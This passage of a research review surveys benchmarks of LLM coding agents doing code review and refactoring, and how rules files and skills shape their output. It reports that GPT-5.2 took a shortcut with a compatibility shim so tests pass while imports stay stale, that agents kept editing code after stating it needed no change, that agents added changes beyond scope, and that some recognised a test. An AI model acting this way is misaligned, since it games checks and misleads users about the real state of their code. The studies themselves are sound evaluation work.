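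The prompt may have encouraged this. It asked for a yes or no first, and for an explanation and a fix only if the answer was no. A model that doesn't reason before answering would therefore have written its verdict before its reasons. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of reviewers for hardware designs, asking for the reasoning before the verdict improved results the most.

The problem now looks much smaller. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models. Under the original scoring, the models rejected 15% of the programs labelled correct, or 20% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. Farrag then checked the labels and found that many of the "correct" programs were wrong. For one of the three problem sets, the original experiment's code defined the tests but never ran them. With corrected labels, the rates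 fell to 3.7% and 5.9%.

Those last figures are probably a little too low, since Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a reviewer had rejected. Even so, many of the supposed false alarms were real bugs. The remaining false alarms could do harm, because 29% of the fixes that reviewers proposed after rejecting a correct program failed the tests or didn't run.

Short functions with clear requirements are also the easy case. As Farrag notes, the twelve models in *RTLReviewBench* rejected between 2% and 59% of correct hardware designs. *CRJudgeBench* (2026) asked models to judge review comments instead of code, and the models caught only 2–21% of the 130 untrustworthy comments, perhaps because checking a comment can mean tracing code elsewhere in the project. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports that F1 fell from 0.847 on synthetic samples to 0.066 on real pull requests. These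 reviewers were mostly looking for bugs, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would notice a needless layer of code.

### Carrying out a refactoring on request

A model that knows which code smell to fix, and roughly where it is, still has a lot of work to do. *SmellBench* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used an agent to insert smells into clean code from seven well-known Python projects, then gave other agents 20 minutes to repair each of the 294 cases. The instructions named the smell and the files involved, and sometimes the methods and classes too.

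The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, identified the right code in 89% of cases and passed the tests in 94%. But a judge model gave it an average of 0.50 out of 1 for removing the smell, compared with 0.97 for the original clean code. Smells that spread across files were the hardest. Shotgun Surgery cases involved 5.7 files on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 edited 2.7 of them when it ran in a second agent program.

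Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* tests newer models on 70 refactorings in ten production codebases. One task is to move the code that deletes a customer's domain from a controller into its own function. The agent succeeds if the tests pass and a judge model ticks every compulsory item on an expert's checklist. For this task, the agent must create the function, call it from the controller, and remove four imports that are no longer used.

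Claude Fable 5 led the table in mid-2026 with 55%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 49%, each with a margin of error of about seven points. On a sample of 30 tasks, scores rose in eight months from under 20% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 45% for Opus 4.7.

Most failures came from unfinished work, such as callers that the agent did not update. Models also often copied logic into a new shared module without deleting the original. The tests still pass in that case, even though a refactoring meant to remove duplication has added some.

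### CodeTaste: the same refactoring with and without instructions

*CodeTaste* (Thillen, Mündler et al., 2026) compared carrying out a refactoring with choosing one, using the same 100 tasks for both. Each task comes from a large refactoring that developers made in a real open-source project. These refactorings changed an average of 91.5 files and about 2,600 lines. The agent starts with the code from before the change and gets one of two descriptions. The detailed description explains the refactoring in about 1,900 characters. The short one, at about 38 characters, gives only a focus area, such as "Improve internal organization and naming".

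The score combines tests with pattern checks. For each task, a model wrote an average of 81 rules for a tool that searches code for patterns. About 63 of them describe old code that the developers removed, and 18 describe new code that they introduced. The score is

alignment = *P* × (rules satisfied / all rules),

where *P* is 1 if the project's tests show no new failures and 0 otherwise. An agent that satisfies 54 of 81 rules scores 0.67 if the tests hold up and nothing if they don't. A rule about old code counts as satisfied only when the pattern has gone completely, so missing one file can cost as much as missing ninety.

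The rules leave an agent some freedom, usually including the choice of names, because Thillen and colleagues had a second model discard rules that enforced arbitrary choices. But a human expert who checked 30 of the rules for new code judged that 5 of the 19 the second model had kept were arbitrary.

Agents given the short description worked in one of three ways: they edited the code directly, wrote a plan and then carried it out in a fresh session, or wrote five plans from which a judge chose one. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was given the detailed description and picked the plan closest to it, so Thillen and colleagues call it an oracle.

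| Model | Detailed description | Short, direct | Short, with a plan | Short, oracle picks the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69.6% | 7.9% | 15.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 34.4% | 7.2% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.1% | 6.2% | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.5% | 7.0% | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 10.7% | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% |

When given detailed descriptions, the models differed mainly in how often they broke something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied 67% of the rules but passed the tests on only 43 of the 100 tasks, while GPT-5.2 satisfied 89% and passed on 76. GPT-5.2 also reached the $11 spending limit on 14 tasks, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

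When given only a focus area, GPT-5.2 edited 632 lines on average, about a third of the 1,954 the developers had changed. Agents that write more code than people do when fixing a bug can evidently change far less code than people do when asked for a broad improvement. The smaller edits broke less, and GPT-5.2 passed the tests on 87 tasks.

Planning nearly doubled GPT-5.2's score, though the margins of error (4.0 points without a plan and 5.6 with one) overlap. It also raised the scores of GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, made almost no difference to Qwen3, and halved MiniMax's score. The oracle's 20.6% shows that GPT-5.2 sometimes came up with a plan close to the developers' choice, but an agent couldn't reach that score for a real user, who has no judge that already knows the answer.

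All five models are now old, and the public *CodeTaste* leaderboard still listed no others in late November 2026. Scale AI's results suggest that newer models would do better with the detailed descriptions, but nobody has published scores that show whether they are better at choosing what to change.

### How the agents went wrong

Thillen and colleagues examined several tasks closely. The percentages below are the shares of rules that GPT-5.2 satisfied, whether or not the tests passed.

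| Project and focus area | Short, direct | With a plan | Oracle picks the plan | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockito: "Improve internal organization and naming" | 0% | 1% | 22.5% | 100% |
| AWS CLI: "Update test mocking dependencies" | 3% | 61% | 81% | 81% |
| Bytebase: "Refactor routing system" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| gqlgen: "Modernize type declarations across the codebase" | 100% | 79% | 100% | 97% |

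Mockito's developers had split one crowded package into five and renamed several core classes. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both fixed misspelled class names but left the structure alone. Writing a plan first didn't help, because the plans were also about typos and names. GPT-5.2 included the split into five packages only when it had to produce five plans, and then in only one of them.

In the AWS command-line tool, the developers replaced an outside package called `mock` with the version built into Python, which meant changing the imports in 178 test files. GPT-5.2 avoided nearly all of that work with a compatibility shim, a small piece of code that makes old code work with something new. A minimal shim of this kind looks like this:

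```python
import sys
from unittest import mock

sys.modules["mock"] = mock
```

After these lines run, any file that imports the old package gets the built-in one. The tests pass, but all 178 files still import a package that no longer exists under that name, and the project has an extra layer that future programmers must understand. As in forge, the agent added code in one place to avoid editing many others.

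Claude Sonnet 4.5 updated 144 of the 178 files but scored only 16%, partly because it imported the built-in version directly instead of through the project's helper files. Thillen and colleagues call that score "a bit harsh".

Other agents made sweeping changes and broke the code. Even when given the detailed description of the Mockito refactoring, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran search-and-replace commands over every Java file in the test directory. The result satisfied 99% of the rules, but the project no longer built.

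The Bytebase agents worked on the wrong part of the system. The developers had standardised the names of page addresses in the web interface, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 reorganised request routing on the server, and GPT-5.2 removed an outdated method from the web interface. Either agent's change could be a reasonable reading of "Refactor routing system".

### Whether agents fail to act on what they know

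GPT-5.2's drop of 62 points has at least three possible causes, so it isn't enough to conclude that agents can refactor but don't. The model may have lacked knowledge of the better design, failed to retrieve knowledge it had, or lacked information about what this project needed.

GPT-5.2 must have known how to replace the imports in the AWS task and taken the shortcut anyway, because it went from 3% to 61% once it wrote a plan, with no new information about the project. Missing knowledge is a better explanation in other cases. The code smell results suggest that models are weak at recognising problems that span several classes, and one of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts on Mockito introduced an interface that the project didn't need.

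Part of the drop occurs because the model has knowledge that it doesn't use without help. Planning and the oracle together recovered about 13 of the 62 points, or a fifth. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026) describes earlier work in which naming the expected kind of refactoring helped models spot opportunities. The reuse experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest the same, since agents read nearly all of their own earlier functions but didn't call many of them.

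However, planning seems to have made GPT-5.2 edit more code without making it better at choosing what to change. With a plan it edited 2.6 times as many lines, but the share that matched the developers' refactoring stayed about the same (15%, compared with 17% without a plan). Some of the apparent failure to apply knowledge may therefore be a lack of effort. Clearer evidence of a gap between knowledge and action would be an agent that judges that code needs no change and then edits it anyway, which the next section discusses.

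The remaining four fifths of the drop could be due to missing knowledge or missing information, and the overall scores can't separate the two. The individual tasks suggest that information matters a lot. The focus area for gqlgen pointed to one obvious change, replacing an old way of writing a type in Go with a newer one, and GPT-5.2 made it everywhere without a plan. "Refactor routing system" could have meant many things, and planning didn't help. An agent can read the whole project, but, as Naur would have expected, the code may not show what bothered its developers at the time.

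The scoring exaggerates the drop because it measures agreement with one choice that one team made. Removing Bytebase's outdated method scored zero, though it may have been worthwhile. Thillen and colleagues acknowledge that other refactorings could be just as valid and that they don't know how well a person would do. They cite a 2025 study by Bo Liu and colleagues in which models found less than a fifth of the refactoring opportunities that people had proposed, but that study also measured agreement with people's choices.

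Researchers could give the 38-character descriptions to experienced programmers who are new to each project. If the programmers also scored around 10%, most of GPT-5.2's drop would be due to the descriptions. Researchers could also show maintainers the agent's refactoring and the original one without saying which is which. If the maintainers often preferred the agent's version, that would be evidence that the agent had made different choices, not bad ones, though they seem unlikely to prefer its version of the shim.

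## What agents do when asked only to refactor

Developers often ask an agent to refactor code without saying what is wrong with it. Unless the request names a specific refactoring from a catalogue, the agent has to decide what to change and when to stop. The most direct evidence on how agents handle this comes from an experiment in which a simulated user asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, regardless of the code's state.

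In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) started with 60 small Java codebases that they considered clean. Fifty were textbook algorithms, such as searching and sorting, each in a single file of 13 to 229 lines. The other ten were student assignments that had received high grades, each with 16 to 34 files and roughly 1,400 to 2,100 lines.

Three GPT models ran in Codex and two Claude models in Claude Code, all at high reasoning effort. Each worked on every codebase for ten turns in one continuous session, so it could see its earlier edits and explanations. Another language model played the developer, under instructions not to say what to change, where, how or why, so it could only ask for more refactoring.

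### When the agents stopped

Only 454 of the 3,000 turns (15%) left the code unchanged. Static analyzers scored the code after every turn. Cognitive complexity, code smells and the estimated effort to fix known problems fell sharply in the first turn, then barely changed. Coupling, the number of other classes a class depends on, kept rising.

The sharp early improvement also means that the starting code wasn't as clean as the experiment assumed, so a first round of edits was often justified. Jiang and colleagues would therefore have accepted an agent that made one pass and stopped on the second turn.

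They measure the amount of editing as churn:

churn = (lines added + lines deleted + lines edited) / lines in the original program,

summed over the turns. Suppose an agent adds 40 lines to a 20-line program in one turn and edits 30 of the resulting 60 lines in the next. The churn is 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, although the program has only tripled in size. The table gives averages for the algorithm programs. The first stop is the first turn that changed nothing, and runs that never stopped count as 10.

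| Model | First stop | Churn before first stop | Churn after first stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | turn 3.2 | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about turn 5 | 8.2 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | close to turn 10 | 9.5 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | close to turn 10 | 20.5 | not stated |
| GPT-5.4 | never | 31.0 | 0 |

Comparing how much the models edited after they first stopped is unfair to Claude Opus 4.8, because they had different numbers of turns left. Opus stopped earliest and edited the most afterwards, which Jiang and colleagues treat as a particularly bad sign, but it had almost seven turns left, while GPT-5.4 had none and therefore scored zero automatically. Opus's churn also fell from roughly four per turn before the stop to about one per turn after it. Over the whole session, GPT-5.4 edited about twice as much as Opus, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 edited the least.

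The multiples are large partly because the programs were short. On the student assignments, churn before the first stop was only 0.47 to 0.88 times the length of the codebase. That is still a lot of editing. At the low end, it is about 660 lines in a 1,400-line codebase.

In CodeTaste, by contrast, GPT-5.2 changed far less code than the developers had. Together, the two experiments suggest that agents are poor at matching how much they edit to what the code needs.

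### More extractions than inlinings

Two opposite refactorings show which way the edits went. Extract moves code into a new function or class, and inline folds it back into its caller. In an invented example, an agent tidying a search function extracts the calculation of a midpoint:

```python
# Before
middle = (low + high) // 2

# After
def midpoint(low, high):
    return (low + high) // 2

middle = midpoint(low, high)
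```

The new function is useful if several parts of the program need a midpoint. If only one does, inlining the function would save the reader from looking it up. A programmer trying to simplify code needs both to extract functions and to inline them.

Jiang and colleagues counted them with RefDiff, a tool that matches the classes and methods in two versions of a program. These are the averages per codebase over ten turns:

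| Model | Algorithms: extractions | Algorithms: inlinings | Assignments: extractions | Assignments: inlinings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 | 7.2 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 0.3 | 22.6 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.3 | 1.2 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4 | 1.1 | 27.5 | 0.5 |

Every model extracted more than it inlined. Across the ten assignments, GPT-5.5 made 226 extractions and one inlining. A short algorithm starts with few functions to inline, which could explain some of the imbalance, but each extraction creates something new to inline, and the assignments had many methods from the start. The counts are good evidence that these models are more inclined to add structure than to remove it. We can't tell from these counts whether the inclination is stronger than in human programmers, who may also extract more than they inline,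 because Jiang and colleagues have no human figures.

Extraction explains only a small part of the growth. Opus added an average of 42.1 classes and methods to each algorithm program and deleted 6.6, but made only 1.4 extractions. RefDiff can record a renaming as one deletion and one addition. Even if every deletion was a renaming, about 34 of the additions had no source in the existing code that RefDiff could detect. They might be input checks, extra features or tests, but the paper doesn't describe them, and nobody checked whether the programs still worked. If the new methods changed what a program did, adding them was not refactoring by Fowler's definition.

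Jiang and colleagues also report that RefDiff recognised only 7–21% of the changes to the algorithm programs as refactorings, and conclude that most of the editing was incidental rewriting. That conclusion is too strong, because RefDiff doesn't detect refactorings inside a method. If an agent replaces a tangled loop with a clear one, it has refactored the code, but RefDiff records an ordinary edit.

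Agents later removed some of the structure they had added. GPT-5.4 removed an average of 13 of its own added elements per algorithm program, compared with 1.5 for GPT-5.5. The formula counts a renamed method as a removed one, so some of these elements may only have been renamed. Deleting something and then restoring it was much rarer. GPT-5.4-mini did this most often, 1.3 times per program, and the Claude models hardly ever did.

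### Editing after writing that no edit is needed

Agents nearly always gave a reason when they left the code alone. Of the 454 unchanged turns, they declined to act in 378, asked for a concrete goal in 275, and wrote that the code was already as good as it should be in 214. Many replies did more than one of these.

Sometimes an agent used this kind of language and edited the code in the same turn. Jiang and colleagues searched all the replies and reasoning for typical phrases and measured how often a match came with an edit. On the algorithm programs, the rates were 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 24% for Claude Opus 4.8, 16% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for the other two GPT models. On the assignments, the rate for Opus was 72%.

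These rates are better read as upper limits on how often a model acts against its own judgement. The phrase detector matched 430 of the 454 unchanged turns, and its reported precision of 0.72 implies about 597 matches in total. The other 167 or so came from turns with edits. Jiang and colleagues count these matches as errors when they calculate the detector's precision, but as contradictions when they calculate the rates above. A reply such as "I won't touch the search loop, which is already clear, but I've split up the printing code" could match the phrases without contradicting anything.

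Even if all 167 were real contradictions, they would make up less than 6% of all turns. The 72% figure for Opus comes from ten codebases, so it covers at most 100 turns.

Editing after a first stop doesn't depend on the phrase detector. An agent that had left a program alone would start changing it again after another vague request, with no new information about the code. Opus did this enough to produce a churn of 6.7. Its decision to stop was evidently easy to overturn, though it may have reinterpreted what the user wanted rather than reassessed the code.

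Jiang and colleagues call this behaviour over-compliance and see it as a form of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with their users. Other researchers trace sycophancy to training on human ratings. The experiment measured over-compliance but didn't test these explanations.

More reasoning didn't help. GPT-5.5 refactored one binary-search program ten times at each of five reasoning settings, from none to extra high. It made substantial edits at every setting, and at higher settings it removed and rebuilt more of its own additions. The test was small, but its result is consistent with Sonar's finding that GPT-5 wrote more code at higher reasoning settings.

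### Whether the user was asking for edits

A user who asks for refactoring ten times presumably wants ten rounds of refactoring. Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, gives a similar explanation for what happens when a model is repeatedly asked for better code. The model receives the conversation so far with each request, but it treats the request as a new problem in which it must suggest improvements to some code, and it hardly matters that it wrote the code itself. Willison has done the same with recipes, asking for guacamole and then several times for a tastier version, and got some bizarre results. If this is right, an agent can keep editing simply because it is following an odd instruction, and the number of edits is weak evidence of how it judges the code.

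Jiang and colleagues accept the objection that their user is a worst case, modelled on someone who directs an agent without reading the code closely. They ran two variations on the prompt, but neither answers this objection. In the first, an expert developer gave concrete directions, and churn before the first stop went up, but an agent with concrete directions ought to make more changes anyway. In the second, every request was just the word "refactor". The agents were often unsure what the user wanted, and some recognised that they were in a test.

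They also tried large open-source projects, including Elasticsearch and Spring Boot. The agents again kept editing and changed thousands of lines in single turns. But projects that large have a lot to improve, so it is harder to call the edits unnecessary.

No developer in these tests told the agents that leaving the code alone was acceptable. If the agents were told this and mostly stopped after one pass, it would suggest that they had been deferring to the user, whereas carrying on would suggest that they thought the code needed more work.

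The objection explains the number of edits better than it explains why the agents mostly added code. A user who asks for more refactoring hasn't asked for more code, and the agents could have used the later turns to inline functions and delete unneeded code.

### Repeated requests without a memory

Code also grew in an experiment without an insistent user. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, had GPT-5.1 refactor 230 Java files "for improved readability" five times each. The files came from a teaching collection of algorithms that follows good practice. Each request contained only the current code, with no record of earlier requests.

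| Round | Lines left unchanged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 86% |
| 4 | 89% |
| 5 | 92% |

The changes stabilized, but the average file grew from 58 lines of code to 73, and from 3.1 methods to about 6. Much of the extra length probably came from splitting code into more methods. In Java, moving a few lines into a new method typically adds three lines, to declare the method, close it and call it. Three extra methods would account for about nine of the fifteen extra lines.

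Peitek and colleagues also made two damaged copies of each file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments, to see whether the starting point mattered. After five rounds, all three versions had about 73 lines of code and 6 methods. GPT-5.1 seems to move code from different starting points towards the same style, with more and shorter methods than the human-written originals. This fits the imbalance between extractions and inlinings, and user pressure can't be the cause here.

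The wording of the request made a large difference. When it emphasised names, the files gained few lines or methods, but the model was still renaming things on about 20% of lines in the later rounds, sometimes switching back and forth between similar names. When the request emphasised comments, the model changed many comments at first and then made fewer changes, although the code still gained lines and methods.

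The general request also led GPT-5.1 to remove nearly all the comments inside the code, reducing the average from 1.3 per file to 0.2. Line counts can hide this change. Some of the comments may have been clutter, but comments can also record why a programmer did something unusual, which Naur thought was the kind of knowledge a program text loses most easily.

Peitek and colleagues ran the existing tests for 154 of the files. The pass rate fell by less than one percentage point per round, and the typical failure involved an edge case such as an empty input. Nobody asked programmers whether the new versions were easier to read, so we don't know whether the extra methods were worth having.

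The two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Jiang and colleagues count a turn as an edit if even one line changes. In the fifth round of the readability experiment, an average of 8% of lines still changed, so by that standard many of those files might not have counted as finished either. But 8% is far smaller than the churn of roughly one per turn that Opus produced even after its first stop.

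One possible reason is that an agent in a continuing session can see that the user has asked again, and may take this to mean that the last answer wasn't good enough. The agents were also able to create new files, and they ran different models. Peitek and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment with the session history included, which would show how much the history matters.

### Refactorings in real projects

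Outside experiments, a developer usually decides whether to ask again and reviews the result. In *Agentic Refactoring*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 14,998 agent commits to 1,613 open-source Java projects and used a detection tool to find 51,412 refactorings. More than a third were in commits whose messages didn't mention refactoring, so agents often restructure code while doing something else. Wang and colleagues found similar scope creep in bug fixes.

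Horikawa and colleagues then compared the 3,907 commits that did state an intention to refactor with human refactoring in earlier studies.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind of change** | | |
| Signatures only, such as a method's name or inputs | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Signatures and the code inside | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Code inside methods only | 27.6% | 24.4% |
| **Stated purpose** | | |
| Maintainability | 52.5% | 11.7% |
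| Readability | 28.1% | 25.7% |
| Reuse | 4.6% | 12.9% |
| Removing duplication | 1.1% | 13.7% |

Agents and people made very similar kinds of change. The study calls changes to signatures "high-level", but these include renaming a method as well as moving a class, so a large share of high-level changes doesn't mean that the agents redesigned much. Renaming variables, parameters, methods and attributes made up 22% of agents' refactorings and, going by the published figures, at most 15% of people's. Extracting a method made up 3% of agents' refactorings.

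The purposes of agents and humans differ much more, but the comparison is rough. A language model classified the agents' purposes from commit messages and similar text, while the human figures come from a survey of Microsoft developers. The model also tended to use "maintainability" as a catch-all. Even so, the agents' 1.1% figure for duplication is very low, given that duplication was the main source of growing verbosity in SlopCodeBench. Agents that create duplicates while adding features seem unlikely to remove them later unless someone asks.

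The effect on quality was small. The typical commit left the number of code smells unchanged, but the average number fell because a few commits removed many. Refactorings that changed both a method's signature and its body improved quality more, and the median class they affected became about 15 lines shorter.

Classes can get shorter even with the growth that Jiang and colleagues found. When an agent extracts part of a class into a subclass, the original shrinks by a median of 87.5 lines, but some of that code moves into the new subclass. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the refactored classes and did not add up the totals for each project, so the projects may have grown while their individual classes shrank.

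The results are mainly about one product, since 89% of the commits came from Codex. They also describe work that developers chose to give to an agent, and the projects accepted 87% of the pull requests in the full sample. Developers may have asked mostly for renaming and tidying because they expected agents to do that well, so we can't infer from the similarity to human refactoring what an agent would choose without guidance.

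Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) come closer to testing that choice in *From Cosmetic to Structural*. They told an agent to improve the maintainability of 24,620 competition programs, one file at a time, and let it decide what to fix and when to stop. It made mostly cosmetic edits. When they ran the same agent on the same files with reports from a static analyzer, it made more structural changes. The agent used a small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, so stronger models may need less help. At least for this model, a bare request to refactor was difficult partly because it didn't say which problems to fix.

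## Rules and skills that an agent reads while writing code

Most coding agents read standing instructions as they work, and developers sometimes use these to ask for simple code. SlopCodeBench measured how such instructions affect the code itself. Most other studies measured only whether the agent completed its task, and their results are mixed.

### How the instructions reach the model

A model works only from its context, the text that the agent program sends it before each response. *Cortex* (2026), on which the table is based, explains when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds each kind of instruction to that text.

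| Text | Where developers put it | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| Rules file (CLAUDE.md) | The project's main folder | At the start of every session |
| Extra rule without file patterns | The folder `.claude/rules/` | At the start of every session |
| Extra rule with file patterns | The same folder | When the agent reads a matching file, or the user's request names one with an @ sign |
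| Skill description | The top of the skill's SKILL.md file | At the start of every session |
| Skill body | The rest of that file | When the agent opens the skill or the user types its name |

If a project has an AGENTS.md but no CLAUDE.md, recent versions of Claude Code read the AGENTS.md. If a skill has file patterns, Claude Code lists it only once the agent works with a matching file.

A short invented skill might look like this:

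```markdown
---
name: plain-python
description: Keeps Python code short. Use when writing or reviewing Python.
---

- Look for a library function before writing a helper.
- Do not check for inputs that cannot occur.
```

At the start of a session, the model receives only the skill's name and description. If the user then asks for a Python function, the agent may decide that the description fits and open the skill, which adds the two rules to the context. Because the agent can also leave the skill unopened, the description has to make clear what the skill does and when to use it. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checked 138,133 public skills and found that 52.3% gave no guidance on when to use them.

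They also tested whether flawed descriptions make skills harder to find, using a simple word search over 20,000 descriptions. The search ranked the right skill first 88.5% of the time when its description was sound and 82.6% when it was flawed. A language model choosing from the same list might do better than a word search. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that agents usually opened the skills meant for their tasks, and that many failures came afterwards.

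Skills exist mainly to save context. A description takes about 100 tokens, and the official recommendation is to keep the body under 5,000. The median SKILL.md file in Li and colleagues' sample had about 1,200 tokens. Twenty typical skills would use about 2,000 tokens at the start of a session, while the same instructions in a rules file would use about 24,000, even for a task as small as correcting a spelling mistake.

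The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that longer rules files also make the model less likely to follow them. It describes a command that proposes cutting what Claude could work out from the code and keeping conventions and the reasons behind them. Those reasons resemble the knowledge that Naur thought a program's text could not show. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports that these files commonly waste space on rarely used instructions that belong in a skill and on style rules that another tool already enforces.

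### What the instructions ask for

Most rules describe the project and don't address simplicity. *Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 679 rules files from GitHub and sorted the 25,532 rules in them. Of these rules, 64.9% gave facts about the project, such as where to find a password. Only 6.5% concerned code style, 5.8% concerned architecture, and 3.0% were "safety" rules, such as a ban on changing unrelated files.

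Developers who want simpler code can install ready-made guidelines. One skill on the public registry skills.sh is based on complaints that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI, made about model-written code. Its description lists four aims: avoid overcomplication, "make surgical changes", state assumptions, and define success in a way that someone can check.

Each aim matches a problem that researchers have measured. Surgical changes would avoid the scope creep in the patches that Wang and colleagues studied. Stating assumptions gives the user a chance to supply missing knowledge about the project. Jiang and colleagues kept asking agents for more refactoring, and a clear definition of success would have helped those agents, which had no way to tell when they were done. The skill applies to writing, reviewing and refactoring code, so an agent that follows its description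 will open it in nearly every coding session, and it saves little context compared with a rules file.

In *KISS Sorcar*, Sen (2026) built a coding agent around the maxim "Keep It Simple, Stupid". Sen put engineering principles into the system prompt, the instructions that come before every conversation, and adjusted them by hand from experience. A separate prompt for resuming long tasks includes an instruction for an agent stuck on one approach to "step back and rethink the strategy from scratch", which could stop it from adding fixes to a design that doesn't work.

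Sen developed the agent with its own help, and its core has only about 2,900 lines. Sen describes the code the agent writes as simple and idiomatic, but reports no measurements of its quality. The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0, compared with 58% for Claude Code. This difference in task success could come from any of the many differences between the two programs.

The next table shows typical rules against excess code. The first four come from a prompt that the SlopCodeBench researchers wrote, and the last is from the rules that Zhang and colleagues tested.

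| Habit | Rule |
|---|---|
| Needless safeguards | Minimise extra defensive checks and unusual error handling |
| Wordiness | Minimise variables used only once and comments that a person wouldn't add |
| Too many layers | Minimise trivial wrappers and large numbers of helper methods |
| Overgrown functions | Write no "god functions", meaning functions that do too many jobs |
| Scope creep | Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features |

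Words such as "extra" and "unnecessary" leave the agent with the difficult decision of what is needed. The rules on layers and overgrown functions also conflict, because the usual way to shrink a large function is to extract helper methods, which add layers. The agent has to judge how many helpers are enough, and the refactoring experiments suggest that agents tend to extract too much.

### SlopCodeBench with better prompts

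Orlanski and colleagues tested two prompts against their standard instructions, which don't mention quality. The "anti-slop" prompt contained the first four rules above and a few similar ones. The "plan-first" prompt contained most of the same rules and gave the agent four steps: plan, write the simple solution, make sure it is correct, and refactor. They ran three GPT models on the benchmark with each prompt.

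| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints with every test passed | Checkpoints with new features working | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Codex | Standard | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 23.5% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 21.4% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT 5.4 | Standard | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
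| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 25.5% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 25.0% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT 5.5 | Standard | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 24.0% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 24.0% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Both prompts improved both quality scores for every model. With the one-page anti-slop prompt, GPT 5.5's erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average of 0.34, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human average of 0.19. The poor scores under the standard instructions partly reflect what the researchers asked for, and the models can do better.

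The scores may exaggerate the improvement, because the anti-slop prompt tells agents to avoid some of the patterns that the scoring penalizes. The researchers' example of verbose code includes single-use variables and needless checks for empty lists, and the prompt warns against both. The prompt's ban on god functions also encourages agents to split large functions, which lowers erosion without removing any code. Only the anti-slop prompt includes this ban, which may be why it reduced erosion more than the plan-first prompt did.

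GPT 5.5 produced correct code less often with either prompt. It passed every test at 29 of the 196 checkpoints with the standard instructions, but at only 18 with the anti-slop prompt and 16 with the plan-first prompt. The other two models had smaller drops, and GPT 5.3 Codex had none with the anti-slop prompt. Each checkpoint repeats earlier tests, so a handful of faults could explain the eleven checkpoints GPT 5.5 lost with the anti-slop prompt. The table also shows only one run for each combination of model and prompt.

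The loss may be real, since an agent trying to avoid defensive checks could omit some that the hidden tests require. Orlanski and colleagues didn't report which kinds of test the prompted agents failed, so the cause is uncertain. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by 12% on average, so the comparison slightly favors them. Experiments with repeated sampling compare such prompts at equal cost.

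Code quality continued to decline at about the same rate. Averaged over the prompts, the scores worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. The one exception was GPT 5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, whose code was cleaner at the end than at the start. Starting with cleaner code still has a lasting benefit. For example, if a prompt lowers the verbosity of the first version from 0.30 to 0.20, and verbosity then rises by 0.013 per checkpoint with or without the prompt, it reaches about 0.29 by the eighth checkpoint with the prompt and 0.39 without it.

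The wording of the anti-slop prompt may explain some of the decline. The prompt has no specific rule against duplication, which accounted for most of the growth in verbosity across the benchmark. At later checkpoints, it also includes the instruction "Focus only on adding in the new features/changes below", which discourages the agent from tidying older code. That instruction can't fully explain the decline, because the decline also continued under the plan-first prompt, which included an instruction to refactor at every checkpoint. The obvious next step, which nobody has yet tried with this benchmark, is to instruct the agent to find and merge duplicated code before it adds anything.

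### Random rules and expert rules

In *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, Zhang and colleagues measured whether rules help an agent fix bugs. They ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and changed only the contents of CLAUDE.md. To save money, they tested the rules on only the 58 of 500 tasks that the agent had solved once or twice in three runs without rules. Rules were unlikely to make a visible difference to tasks that the agent always or never solved.

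| Contents of CLAUDE.md | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Three community rules files chosen at random | 63.8% |
| Best-practice rules written by the researchers | 63.8% |
| Popular community rules | 60.3% |
| The popular rules with their sentences shuffled | 56.9% |
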